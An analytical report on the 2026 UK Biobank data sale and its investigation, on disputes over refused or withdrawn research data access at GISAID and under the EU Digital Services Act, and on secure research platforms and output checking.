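On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba Group. UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, whose June report describes the failure in unusual detail.

The committee wasn't independent. Its chair also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. But it brought in an outside risk expert, and many of its findings are embarrassing for UK Biobank, which makes them easier to believe. The weakest parts of the report rely on what the Chinese hospitals told UK Biobank. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee acknowledges that UK Biobank had little opportunity to check those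 accounts.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank began sharing data in 2012, before secure platforms like the one now in use were available. Its staff checked that applicants were genuine researchers, the applicant's institution signed the agreement, and the researchers downloaded de-identified files to their own computers. At first each project received only the data it needed to test a particular hypothesis. When genetic data arrived in 2016 and 2017, UK Biobank also began to approve exploratory projects, which could receive much broader datasets.

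Whole genome sequences later made the collection too large to send out, so UK Biobank commissioned its Research Analysis Platform, which opened to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could never download the sequences, but they could download most other data until the middle of 2024, when UK Biobank ended most downloads. By then it had sent files to more than 4,000 projects. About 3,000 of these were still running and could keep their copies until their three-year contracts ended.

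### What the sellers offered

UK Biobank staff looked through more than 160 listings on Xianyu from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data.

The seller claimed that the first of the three advertised tables covered all 500,000 participants, including their coded diagnoses. When staff posed as a buyer, the seller sent screenshots showing only some of the participants and a few types of data. The figure of 500,000 therefore comes from the seller, who had a reason to exaggerate, though a broad exploratory project could well have had access to nearly everyone's records.

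Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told the House of Commons on 23 April that such datasets might include month and year of birth, lifestyle, mental health and blood measurements (transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). He would not give a "100% assurance" that nobody could identify a participant. His caution was sensible, because the Guardian's reporter had easily found a volunteer's record a month earlier.

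UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, and Murray told MPs that the vendor thought so too, but the evidence for this isn't strong. Buyers and sellers on Xianyu have to transfer files elsewhere, for instance through an online storage drive, so Xianyu's records may not show every deal. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from the third listing, and a researcher in Beijing apparently obtained a dataset by contacting the second seller, so an earlier buyer could have obtained data too.

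Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments became involved. By the morning of 21 April, the ones UK Biobank had reported were gone. A few new ones had appeared, and Alibaba removed those too. It now automatically searches the site for listings that mention UK Biobank.

### Tracing a listing to a project

UK Biobank gives each participant a different code in each project, mainly so that researchers can't combine their files. The codes also let its analysts trace leaked data by looking for a project that received every code shown in a seller's screenshot.

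A rough calculation shows how few codes they need. Suppose that each project's 500,000 codes are a random selection from the 9 million seven-digit numbers. A code from one project then has a 1 in 18 chance of also appearing in any other given project. If there are 4,000 other projects and the screenshot shows k codes, the expected number of wrong projects that contain all of them is

4,000 × (1/18)^k.

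With one code, about 222 wrong projects would fit. With five codes, the expected number of wrong projects is about 0.002, so a picture of five rows would almost certainly identify a single project. The method still works if someone converts the file to another format, which might remove a watermark like AI-READI's.

A seller can prevent the codes from being used to trace the data by deleting or replacing them. UK Biobank could still recognise the data from the measurements, but those are usually the same in every project that received them. Even a successful trace identifies only the project, which may include several institutions and dozens of people.

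| Case | Evidence | Project it pointed to | Explanation by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listing | Screenshots from the seller | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate used a colleague's account |
| Second listing | A screenshot | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | None |
| Second listing | A dataset | Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, with three collaborators | None |
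| Third listing | An extract of the data | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |
| MUMDATA, a Chinese training company | A sample dataset from an informant | None conclusively | Still under investigation |
| MUMDATA | A screenshot in its training materials | Soochow University | Still under investigation |

The codes in the second listing's screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, but the lead researcher there examined the seller's dataset and said it wasn't the data the project had received. UK Biobank's analysts agreed, and traced the dataset to the Shanghai project instead. The seller may have had data from both projects, or may have copied the screenshot from someone else's advert. UK Biobank banned the two hospitals in the Beijing project, though it may reconsider after the investigation. The committee mentions letters to the Shanghai hospital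 and its collaborators, but no ban.

On 25 April, a second anonymous informant alerted UK Biobank to MUMDATA, accusing the company of using participants' data without permission. The committee doesn't explain why analysts couldn't link the informant's sample to a project, but someone may have removed or changed the codes.

### Borrowed accounts

The identity checks failed after registration. In the first and third cases, the hospitals said that the people who took the data had never registered for the project and had used the account of someone who had. UK Biobank may have vetted the account holders properly, but it couldn't tell from a password whether the account holder was the person logging in.

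This differs from Murray's statement to MPs in April that the incident was "a legitimate download of legitimate data by a legitimately accredited organisation". The organisations did have approval, but in these two cases the people who took the data did not.

UK Biobank had added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, after its platform provider reported suspicious activity. This makes a stolen password less useful but does little to stop a researcher from logging a colleague in. The committee doesn't establish whether the account holders shared their access or had it stolen. Theft would call for better security, whereas sharing would suggest that researchers found it too much trouble to register a colleague.

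UK Biobank also asks each institution to confirm every year that everyone with access has registered, but a hospital that doesn't know about a borrowed account will confirm this in good faith. UK Biobank could get its own evidence from unannounced checks of who is using an account, or from alerts when one account is active in two places.

The contract was more useful here than the registration. The postgraduate and the temporary employee may never have agreed to UK Biobank's terms, but their hospitals had, so UK Biobank could hold the hospitals responsible. It banned Second Xiangya and Tongji and began closing their other projects. It was less strict with Second Xiangya's parent university, Central South, which has its own projects, and the committee reports only that UK Biobank would seek assurances from it. UK Biobank had been stricter with Yale, which Murray named as the American university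 it had suspended over one careless researcher.

### Tables exported as results

On the platform, UK Biobank marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created themselves, because they needed their results for publication. A user could therefore get participants' records out in three steps:

1. Open a table that UK Biobank supplied.
2. Change it, perhaps by keeping only some of the columns, and save it as a new file.
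3. Download the new file as a result.

UK Biobank prohibited this and trained researchers not to do it, but the platform did not check what the new file contained. The restriction depended on who had created a file, so it offered almost no protection against someone willing to break the rules.

UK Biobank knew about the gap and was already buying an automated system to check outgoing files. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform until such checks were in place. Meanwhile, researchers could use diagnoses and questionnaire answers there without those checks. It's hard to see why only the family doctors' records had to wait, although requiring checks for all the data would probably have meant closing the platform or checking thousands of researchers' files by hand.

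medConfidential makes this point more angrily. In medConfidential's *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context*, it complains that UK Biobank let users download from an environment it had called secure, after telling people that downloads had stopped. That is largely fair. UK Biobank had told the public that, with a few exceptions, further releases of data were available only on "this secure platform". Most readers would have taken that to mean that the data could not leave. In the House of Lords, a speaker rejected the idea that a few bad apples were to blame, because "the platform allowed data to be downloaded", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

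UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered tables on the platform and then exported them. This is plausible for the two cases in which hospitals identified someone. It's closer to a guess for the second listing, because nobody has explained how that data got out. The codes show which project a file came from but not how it was taken, so a seller could also have used an older download. Checks on exports would stop people from exporting altered tables, but they wouldn't stop anyone from selling data downloaded earlier.

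UK Biobank might be able to answer the question from the platform's logs. It obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and had started to review them by June, but the committee warned that they might be incomplete.

### A warning from outside

UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, and it had other systems for finding public copies. Neither the company nor these systems detected the listings. The outside risk expert concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might not have known about the sale.

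This failure is surprising because the listings were on a large public marketplace and mentioned UK Biobank by name. A regular search in Chinese would probably have found them. UK Biobank's daily scans mainly covered code-sharing sites, where researchers leak data by accident, and it seems to have looked less at places where someone would advertise data.

The platform provider also checked for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. A modest table of diagnoses may not have looked unusual among thousands of researchers' results. The committee doesn't report when the three listings first appeared, so it's unclear how long buyers had to find them.

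UK Biobank opened an investigation within an hour of receiving the email and notified the ICO three days later. The chief executive heard the news on the second day, and the full board only after a week.

### Copies nobody has confirmed deleting

Even a perfect lock on the platform wouldn't affect the files that researchers had downloaded before 2024. The committee gives approximate figures:

- About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the change of policy.
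- About 700 institutions, whose agreements had expired, had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.
- About 200 institutions had exemptions from the 2024 restriction, typically until the end of 2026.
- An unknown number may have downloaded participants' records from the platform against the rules.

If the 700 are all among the 1,500, which seems likely, nearly half of the institutions that could download data had not met a basic duty in the contract. Many of them have probably deleted the files but ignored the reminder, or the researcher in charge has moved on. But UK Biobank can't tell those institutions from ones that still have the data on an old server.

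About 1,200 other projects were still running in April 2026 with downloaded data they were entitled to have, and the last was due to end by April 2027. One of them was at Second Xiangya Hospital. After tracing the first listing to the hospital, UK Biobank told it to delete its earlier downloads. The hospital confirmed that it had, but UK Biobank has to rely on that assurance, as it does with most institutions.

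The committee wants UK Biobank to demand confirmation of deletion and audit the institutions that pose the most risk. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, has also told researchers that it will readmit institutions to the reopened platform only if they have deleted the data from their finished projects. This gives UK Biobank leverage over a university with a dozen active projects, but not over one that finished its only project in 2019 and has no plans to return.

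medConfidential argues that the problem is already beyond repair. In a June 2026 response to an exchange of letters on the Science Media Centre's website, medConfidential (2026) says of the health records, questionnaires and summaries of genetic data that "it has all leaked", and complains that the committee's report doesn't tell anyone so. The public evidence doesn't prove that. The Guardian found one large file of diagnoses, and a seller claimed to have tables covering everyone, but neither shows that outsiders have every questionnaire and genetic summary. UK Biobank can't prove the opposite either, because it doesn't know where all its old files are.

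medConfidential isn't a neutral observer. In medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), written shortly before the sale came to light, it describes being asked by Collins to examine UK Biobank's processes in 2023, and says that Collins then withdrew cooperation. Still, its main concern, that UK Biobank had lost track of who held its data, fits well with the committee's figure of 700.

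### Why three listings don't give a rate

UK Biobank found the three listings by searching one website after a tip-off. That search would have missed a seller who used a private chat group or called the dataset something else. Three listings among more than 4,000 projects is fewer than one per thousand, but this is a minimum estimate of how many projects sell their data, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate is.

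The case also can't show whether Chinese researchers are more likely to misuse data. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ article from before the listings came to light, reports that one in five successful applications came from China. If leaks were equally likely everywhere, the chance that three independent ones would all come from China would be (1/5)^3, or 0.8%. This low probability isn't strong evidence of a difference, because UK Biobank was searching a Chinese marketplace, where a dishonest researcher in the US would have little reason to advertise. To compare countries, UK Biobank would need to search equally hard in each.

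The platform's logs could provide a better estimate if UK Biobank can use them to recover the files researchers exported. It could open 3,000 of those files at random and count how many contained participants' records. If none did, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%. That might not be reassuring, because 0.1% of a million exported files would still be a thousand files. The count also wouldn't distinguish careless researchers from thieves, and it would miss anyone who used an old download.

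### The committee's recommendations

UK Biobank has accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. The most important for researchers are to stop anyone from taking participant-level data off the platform, remove old downloads, and review how UK Biobank approves and monitors its users, including whether it should punish them more severely. UK Biobank will also set up its own security team to look for misuse. Incidents must now be reported to a board committee within 24 hours.

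These are sensible responses, but they barely address shared accounts, which were central to the two cases that have been explained. The review of access procedures could cover them. The committee is also too confident when it writes that the incident "should no longer be possible" once UK Biobank checks outgoing files. The checks would make it much harder to export a table, but someone with an old copy could still sell it.

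The committee judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident rapidly, partly because no sales had been confirmed and partly because outsiders were thought unlikely to identify anyone. Rocher's earlier objection applies here too: data can be identifiable even if nobody is known to have been identified from them. Removing the adverts also didn't delete the sellers' files, so the data were less clearly contained than the adverts. The public leaks that Rocher counted, although probably mostly accidental, are another good reason not to treat the three listings as an isolated event.

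### Closing the platform and telling participants

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April at the government's request. The shutdown began at 10:45 that morning, shortly before the minister's statement to MPs, and stopped any analyses that were running. An email to 28,582 researchers said that the platform should be available again in early May.

Almost all of the researchers affected had nothing to do with the sale, and some soon reported that they were missing deadlines for theses and conferences. UK Biobank stopped charging for storage and later extended every project by six months. It also closed the applications it had been considering, so those applicants will have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). In July it postponed its next release of new data to the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's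 *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

Many participants learned about the sale from the news because UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to announce anything before the minister did. UK Biobank emailed about 313,000 people between 28 April and 1 May, and posted letters to another 112,000 by 7 May. The committee found that the delay in contacting participants caused more dissatisfaction than anything else, and described the reaction of people who heard from the media first as a "trust shock".

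Few participants withdrew, however. By 22 May UK Biobank had received 276 requests to withdraw and had confirmed 158 of them. Nine people had changed their minds and the other 109 were undecided. The confirmed withdrawals were about one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank could contact. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to a similar number, 166.

The low number of withdrawals suggests that most participants still support the study, or at least don't object strongly enough to leave. But it's a poor measure of how worried they are, because withdrawing can't retrieve a copy that someone has already taken, and a participant who has lost trust might stop answering questionnaires instead. UK Biobank could check for this by comparing questionnaire response rates before and after April.

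### Reopening

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for reopening the platform: outside experts had to confirm that it was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each project and institution had to meet its obligations on training, annual reports and deletion.

The committee had called for the security review to start immediately, but UK Biobank didn't publish the contract award until 9 July, according to *Security Review following a data incident* (2026), an entry on Find Tender, the government's procurement website. Collins planned to let researchers back in stages from September. At first they would be able to analyse data but not take any results away. Later in the year, staff would begin checking a limited number of files by hand.

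The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November. Collins said UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. After approval, it would contact each project's leaders and readmit researchers in phases.

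The approval may have come since or be close. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December "with the dataset reopening". The university's user group will discuss what researchers may take off the platform, and a UK Biobank trainer will give an update on the staged return. The invitation gives no date for the reopening. In early December, more than seven months after UK Biobank promised access by early May, researchers still had no published date for all of them to resume work.

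## Refused, delayed and withdrawn access

Almost all the researchers who lost access to UK Biobank's platform in 2026 had done nothing wrong. Other gatekeepers have also rejected people with a legitimate need, left their requests unanswered or ended arrangements that had worked for years. These failures are harder to count than leaks because a study prevented by a refusal is never published. Two of the best-documented disputes concern virus sequences and social media records.

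### Why countries trusted GISAID

GISAID is a database of virus genomes that opened in 2008 for influenza and expanded greatly during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held 17.6 million sequences of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, at the end of January 2026, according to GISAID (2026). Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, and not to pass sequences to anyone who hasn't accepted the same agreement. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) calls this "verifiable, rather than anonymous access".

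Poorer countries had good reason to want such terms. In early 2007 Indonesia was withholding bird flu samples from the World Health Organization (WHO) because a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Laboratories also worried that richer teams abroad would publish their data before they could. Under GISAID's terms, a laboratory that submits sequences keeps its rights in them and can expect credit, but the terms don't guarantee anyone a vaccine.

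GISAID says that the average country shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 sequences only on GISAID. That average gives the Bahamas the same weight as the United States, so it doesn't mean that 90% of all sequences are only there. Habit may explain part of countries' reliance on GISAID, since laboratories tend to submit where everyone else does. But even GISAID's critics accept that many countries submit mainly there.

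The ban on redistribution hinders science because researchers can't publish the sequences behind a result, so readers have to get them from GISAID. In January 2021 Rolf Apweiler, co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, and other scientists called for fully open sharing. Apweiler argued that the ban was making it harder to understand the virus's rapid changes, according to UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*.

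### Suspended accounts

In March 2023 an international team analysed genetic data from the Huanan market in Wuhan, which the Chinese Center for Disease Control had put on GISAID. The team published a report saying that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market. GISAID temporarily suspended the team's accounts. In an email to the team, GISAID (2023) said it had no choice because they hadn't answered its message of 13 March.

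A reporter for Science Chronicle (2025) later asked GISAID whether anyone had warned the authors that they would lose access. A spokesperson replied that the authors knew publication would violate the access agreement, which does not establish that anyone had warned them about losing access. The spokesperson also said that GISAID suspends people only as a last resort.

GISAID has to protect the laboratories that submit data, or they will stop submitting. In this case, though, the data came from a government agency with an obvious interest in conclusions about the origin of the pandemic. Rules that protect small laboratories from being scooped can also help such an agency delay unwelcome findings.

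### Cut data feeds

Websites that track new variants need more than an ordinary GISAID account. They rely on a feed, a file of all the sequences that GISAID regularly updates for them. Access to feeds was already contentious when *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) described a developer's application for one to display mutations on a public genome browser.

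GISAID has since ended at least four feeds, and in January 2026 it published its reasons along with redacted correspondence. All four users kept their ordinary accounts. GISAID alleges that one of them, an evolutionary biologist, shared the feed's login and let people who had never accepted the terms see the data. In a letter dated 3 January, GISAID (2026) confirmed that it had ended the researcher's March 2020 agreement. If the allegation is true, GISAID had a strong case, because sharing a login defeats the purpose of registration.

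The developer of CoV-Spectrum, a site that monitors variants, had promised to show only totals. GISAID (2026) complained that the site also let anonymous visitors retrieve the mutations and other details of more than 17 million genomes. Anyone can rebuild a full sequence by combining its list of mutations with a public reference genome, so this derived data reveals the original. The developer replied that it had never been possible to download sequences in bulk. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a program could in principle collect the mutations and rebuild the sequences.

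Outbreak.info, another tracking site, had agreed to update its pages daily. GISAID (2026) says the site went 37 days without an update while still downloading the data. GISAID could reasonably ask what the downloads were for, but ending the feed also prevented the site from bringing its pages up to date.

GISAID's case for cutting off Nextstrain, a widely used site that draws family trees of viruses, looks the weakest. GISAID had supplied Nextstrain's data feed since January 2020 and stopped on 1 October 2025, with immediate effect. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, say that GISAID first cited limited resources. It also said that too few people were downloading the regional data packages that Nextstrain prepared for GISAID's website. The packages had been downloaded 88 times by 79 users in seven months. Bedford and Neher replied that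 the packages were a by-product, and that Nextstrain's public page had received more than 36,000 visitors over the same period.

By mid-October GISAID had raised a further objection, telling Bedford, who runs Nextstrain, in an email that he seemed to be using the data for purposes it hadn't approved and had republished some of it (GISAID, 2026). Bedford says GISAID had known from the start that the feed supported several trees. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the finished trees. Bedford wrote that he would like to proceed, but GISAID says he never followed up. His team had doubts about the arrangement because they change their software continually and wanted to keep their own analyses separate from other people's.

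Bedford and Neher reported in February 2026, in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, that their team had heard nothing more and assumed the feed would not return. Nextstrain still publishes weekly analyses of openly available sequences, but those sequences come from fewer countries. Data from some of the laboratories whose rights GISAID protects are therefore missing from the pages that many health agencies consult.

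### Alternatives to one gatekeeper

Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that countries can't build a global system around a private organisation that can cut off access on its own authority, and it criticises GISAID's opaque governance. It also objects to the alternatives, because the main open databases allow anonymous downloads, which many countries wanted to avoid, and a government that runs a database can cut its funding or block foreigners during a political dispute. It calls for the WHO to run a database under principles that its authors proposed. WHO members are still negotiating how to share samples and sequences, and in May 2026 they extended the talks (WHO, 2026).

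Some scientists have started their own database, Pathoplexus, which listed 15 collections in September, including Ebola, measles and mpox, but not influenza or SARS-CoV-2 (Pathoplexus, 2026). It gives laboratories another option for some future outbreaks but doesn't replace the feeds that GISAID cut.

### Social media data before the new laws

Facebook agreed in 2018 to share data with researchers through Social Science One, an academic body that would choose the projects so that the company couldn't favour friendly ones. The main dataset, on links people had shared, was due within months but didn't arrive until 2020. Social Science One couldn't check the data Facebook supplied, and in 2021 a researcher noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match ones Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook had left out about half of its American users, mostly those whose political leanings it couldn't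 determine.

Twitter, now X, withdrew its generous free service for academics in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Both companies had offered access voluntarily, so researchers had little recourse when it ended.

### Who qualifies under Article 40

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

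Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers apply to the company for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for the status of "vetted researcher". In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

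Applicants for non-public data must work for a research organisation, though not necessarily in the EU. They must be free of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, and ask for no more than the study requires. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian coordinator HAKOM, adds that they must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results.

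An application then goes through several steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform is based.
2. The researcher's own coordinator, if it received the application, gives an opinion that doesn't bind anyone.
3. The coordinator where the platform is based decides. This is usually Ireland's.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must obey unless it gets the request changed or overturned.
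5. The platform provides the data in a form the coordinator has chosen, such as a download or a secure system.

Platforms may suggest a form of access, but the European Commission's detailed rules don't require the coordinator to accept it. The law firm Matheson describes the later stages in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A platform can ask for amendments and go to mediation, or appeal under Irish law within a short time limit. Researchers who get the data can lose access at any time if they break the terms.

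### No approvals in almost a year

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that it failed five of seven criteria. For example, the applicants hadn't justified the data and time periods well enough or proved that they could keep the data secure.

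Goanta and Iamnitchi had also failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. A request for a translation might have fixed that in a day. But they take much of the blame. They had applied the standards of a grant application to what turned out to be a legal procedure, and had applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which will be easier at a large university.

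By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained data. On 16 September, almost eleven months after the first applications, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators still hadn't approved any, as Bruns (2026) noted at the time in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Some delay is normal for a new procedure, but a study of an election is much less useful if the data arrive after the next election.

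Researchers have had more success getting public data, though this depends on the company. A tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin asks researchers to report the outcomes of their applications. According to Bruns, X had rejected about three-quarters of the applications reported for it, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. People with a grievance may be more likely to report, and the two companies may attract different applicants. Even so, the difference is very large for two companies applying the same law.

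The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking several of the Act's transparency rules, including the one on researchers' access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that X had unlawfully restricted access to public data by charging for it and had turned down researchers outside the EU. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

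### Britain's options

Britain has a law that would allow a similar scheme but hasn't yet created one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a system for researchers who study online safety. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report by the communications regulator, offers three options:

- Regulators could clarify what researchers may already do, such as collecting public posts automatically or asking users to donate their own data. This would be cheap but would release little non-public data.
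- The law could require companies to approve researchers and supply data themselves, with a regulator to enforce the duty. This could be quick, but researchers would have no say in which data they got.
- An independent intermediary could approve researchers and arrange access, or even store the data. This could open up more sensitive data, but it would be expensive, and it's unclear whether any existing body could do the job.

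Ofcom thinks no single option would be enough. A taskforce funded by Britain's public research funder reached a similar conclusion in a September 2026 report, summarised in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, recommends clearer guidance now and a statutory intermediary later, because nobody has yet decided who would run or pay for one.

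### Whether the data holder should judge need

Organisations that hold data usually know it best. They can tell an applicant that a variable is unreliable or that a smaller file would be enough, and they take much of the blame if data leaks. Social media companies argued during the drafting of the EU's rules that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, but Weller pointed out that the same companies sell data to paying customers.

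A simple calculation shows why an honest data holder might still refuse too often. Suppose that a project would produce a benefit B if the researcher behaves and a harm L if the researcher misuses the data, and let p be the chance of misuse. Approval does more good than harm on average if

p < B / (B + L).

If misuse would do ten times as much harm as proper use would do good, the holder should approve anyone with less than about a 9% chance of misusing the data. But suppose the holder bears all the harm, through fines and bad publicity, and receives only a tenth of the benefit. Its own threshold is then about 1%, so it would refuse an applicant with a 5% chance of misuse, even though approval would be better for society. If the research might embarrass the holder, its benefit could be negative, and it would refuse everybody.

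Data holders can also be biased towards granting access. A repository may need a long list of users to keep its funding, while participants bear most of the harm if a medical record leaks. Outside judges can therefore help guard against both biases, but they need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad request and, judging by Article 40's first year, they can be slow. A reasonable compromise would let the holder advise on the data and the risks, and leave the decision to somebody with no stake in the findings.

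### Appeals that someone else decides

| Route | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GISAID data feeds | GISAID | GISAID's Compliance Board, in at least one case |
| Public data under Article 40 | The platform | The European Commission can penalise the platform |
| Non-public data under Article 40 | The coordinator where the platform is based | National courts |
| Ofcom's second option | The platform | The platform, with a regulator to enforce its duties |
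| Ofcom's third option | The intermediary, sometimes with the platform | The intermediary can mediate |

GISAID says its Compliance Board reviewed an appeal over one of the four feeds and upheld the decision. But it also says members of the board had guided the audits that led to the terminations, so the appeal was hardly independent. Ofcom's third option could have a similar flaw, because in one version the intermediary helps the company assess a request and then mediates if the researcher objects to the result.

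The main argument against outside appeals is that they take time and money that small repositories don't have. Courts are too slow for somebody tracking a new variant. But a panel of two or three people from other repositories could decide most cases from written submissions within a few weeks.

Users need more protection against losing access than against being refused it, because other people may depend on what they have built. A repository could give 30 days' notice and keep access open during an appeal, unless data are leaking. Notice gives a dishonest user time to copy more data, but a user who has had a feed for five years already has nearly all of it.

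### Publishing the reasons

When GISAID first announced in September 2025 that some users had broken its terms, it declined to give details. The account it published in January was much more useful because readers could compare it with the users' replies. However, publishing reasons can also identify the people accused. Although GISAID removed the users' names, its descriptions were so specific that Nextstrain's team immediately recognised Bedford as "individual four". A false accusation could do lasting damage to somebody in such a small field.

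Coordinators should at least tell refused applicants why they were refused. Irish law requires the coordinator to notify them of its decision in writing, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). Other researchers can learn from Goanta and Iamnitchi's mistakes only because the pair chose to write about their rejection. Coordinators could also publish how many applications failed each criterion, without names. This might teach dishonest applicants something about how to pass, but most of the criteria are already public.

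### Country and employer as grounds for refusal

The Commission's decision against X limits both grounds for refusing access to public data. A platform can't refuse researchers solely because they have no institutional affiliation, and the Act requires the research to concern risks in the EU but doesn't require the researcher to live there. For non-public data, researchers must be affiliated with an institution, as they must at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. This excludes freelance journalists, but it gives the regulator an organisation to hold responsible.

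GISAID, by contrast, made its agreements only with individuals, which it says the original submitters of data requested. This allows people without a prestigious employer to get access, but it also means that a public service used by thousands of people can depend on one person's standing with GISAID, as Nextstrain did.

A researcher's nationality is a poor guide to whether they can be trusted, and refusing access because of it invites retaliation. If European repositories exclude Chinese researchers, Chinese laboratories have less reason to share virus sequences. But a country's laws can matter, because a repository may have no realistic way to enforce a contract there, or the government may be able to demand the files from the researcher's university. In those cases, researchers from that country could analyse the data on the repository's computers, which would be less insulting than a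 refusal and would keep the files out of the government's reach.

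## Replacing downloads with secure platforms

Letting researchers analyse data on the repository's own computers is the main alternative to trusting them with a copy. *Providing secure access to data for health research*, from the large British health study Our Future Health, describes this as a shift from "data sharing", in which researchers receive extracts, to "data access", in which they analyse the data where it is held, with strict limits on what they can take away. Government policy in England now makes such platforms the default for research on NHS records.

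### From login to released result

A typical project on a secure research platform goes through five steps:

1. The researcher logs in, usually with a password and a second proof of identity, and gets a desktop or notebook that runs on the platform.
2. The platform opens the datasets that the project has approval to use, alongside statistics software. It blocks downloads, and often also blocks the internet and copying text to the researcher's own machine.
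3. It keeps a log of who logged in, which files they opened and what they ran.
4. The researcher moves the results they want to take away into a holding area.
5. A person or a program checks each file, then releases it, rejects it or asks for changes.

The other controls achieve little without a final output check, because researchers can export records as "results". UK Biobank believes the people behind the 2026 listings did this. In spring 2026, medConfidential's briefing *Annex 4* described UK Biobank as running a secure platform "seemingly without output checking".

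Platforms also have to control uploads. UK Biobank is adding restrictions on uploads from untrusted sources. An uploaded program could contain a hidden way to send data out, and a researcher who uploaded a list of named people with their birthdays and operations could re-identify participants without exporting anything. But researchers often need to upload their own code, so a complete ban would make the platform useless.

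No platform can stop someone from photographing the screen. But at 40 rows per photograph, copying a table of 500,000 participants would take 12,500 photographs, so photographs mainly threaten the privacy of participants whom the photographer is looking for.

### What an output check looks for

Checkers look in tables for small numbers that can identify individuals. Charts can reveal just as much. A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive over time and drops at each death, so in a study of 30 patients it gives the timing of nearly every death. Checkers also need a record of earlier releases, in case someone could work out small numbers by subtracting one table from another.

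A table with one row per participant is easy to recognise if it has half a million rows and a column of participant codes. Someone could disguise it by deleting the codes, shuffling the rows or splitting the table into many small files. But the platform holds the original data, so a program could search each outgoing file for combinations of values that match real participants.

Researchers can also export records without noticing. Each dot in a scatter plot is usually a person, and a plot saved as a vector file, which stores shapes as coordinates instead of pixels, can contain each person's values almost exactly. The statistics language R normally keeps a copy of the data inside a saved linear regression, so a file that seems to contain only five coefficients may include the data of every patient in the analysis. Exporting the coefficients as plain text solves this. Large trained models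 have no such easy fix, because they can retain records in a form that no checker can read.

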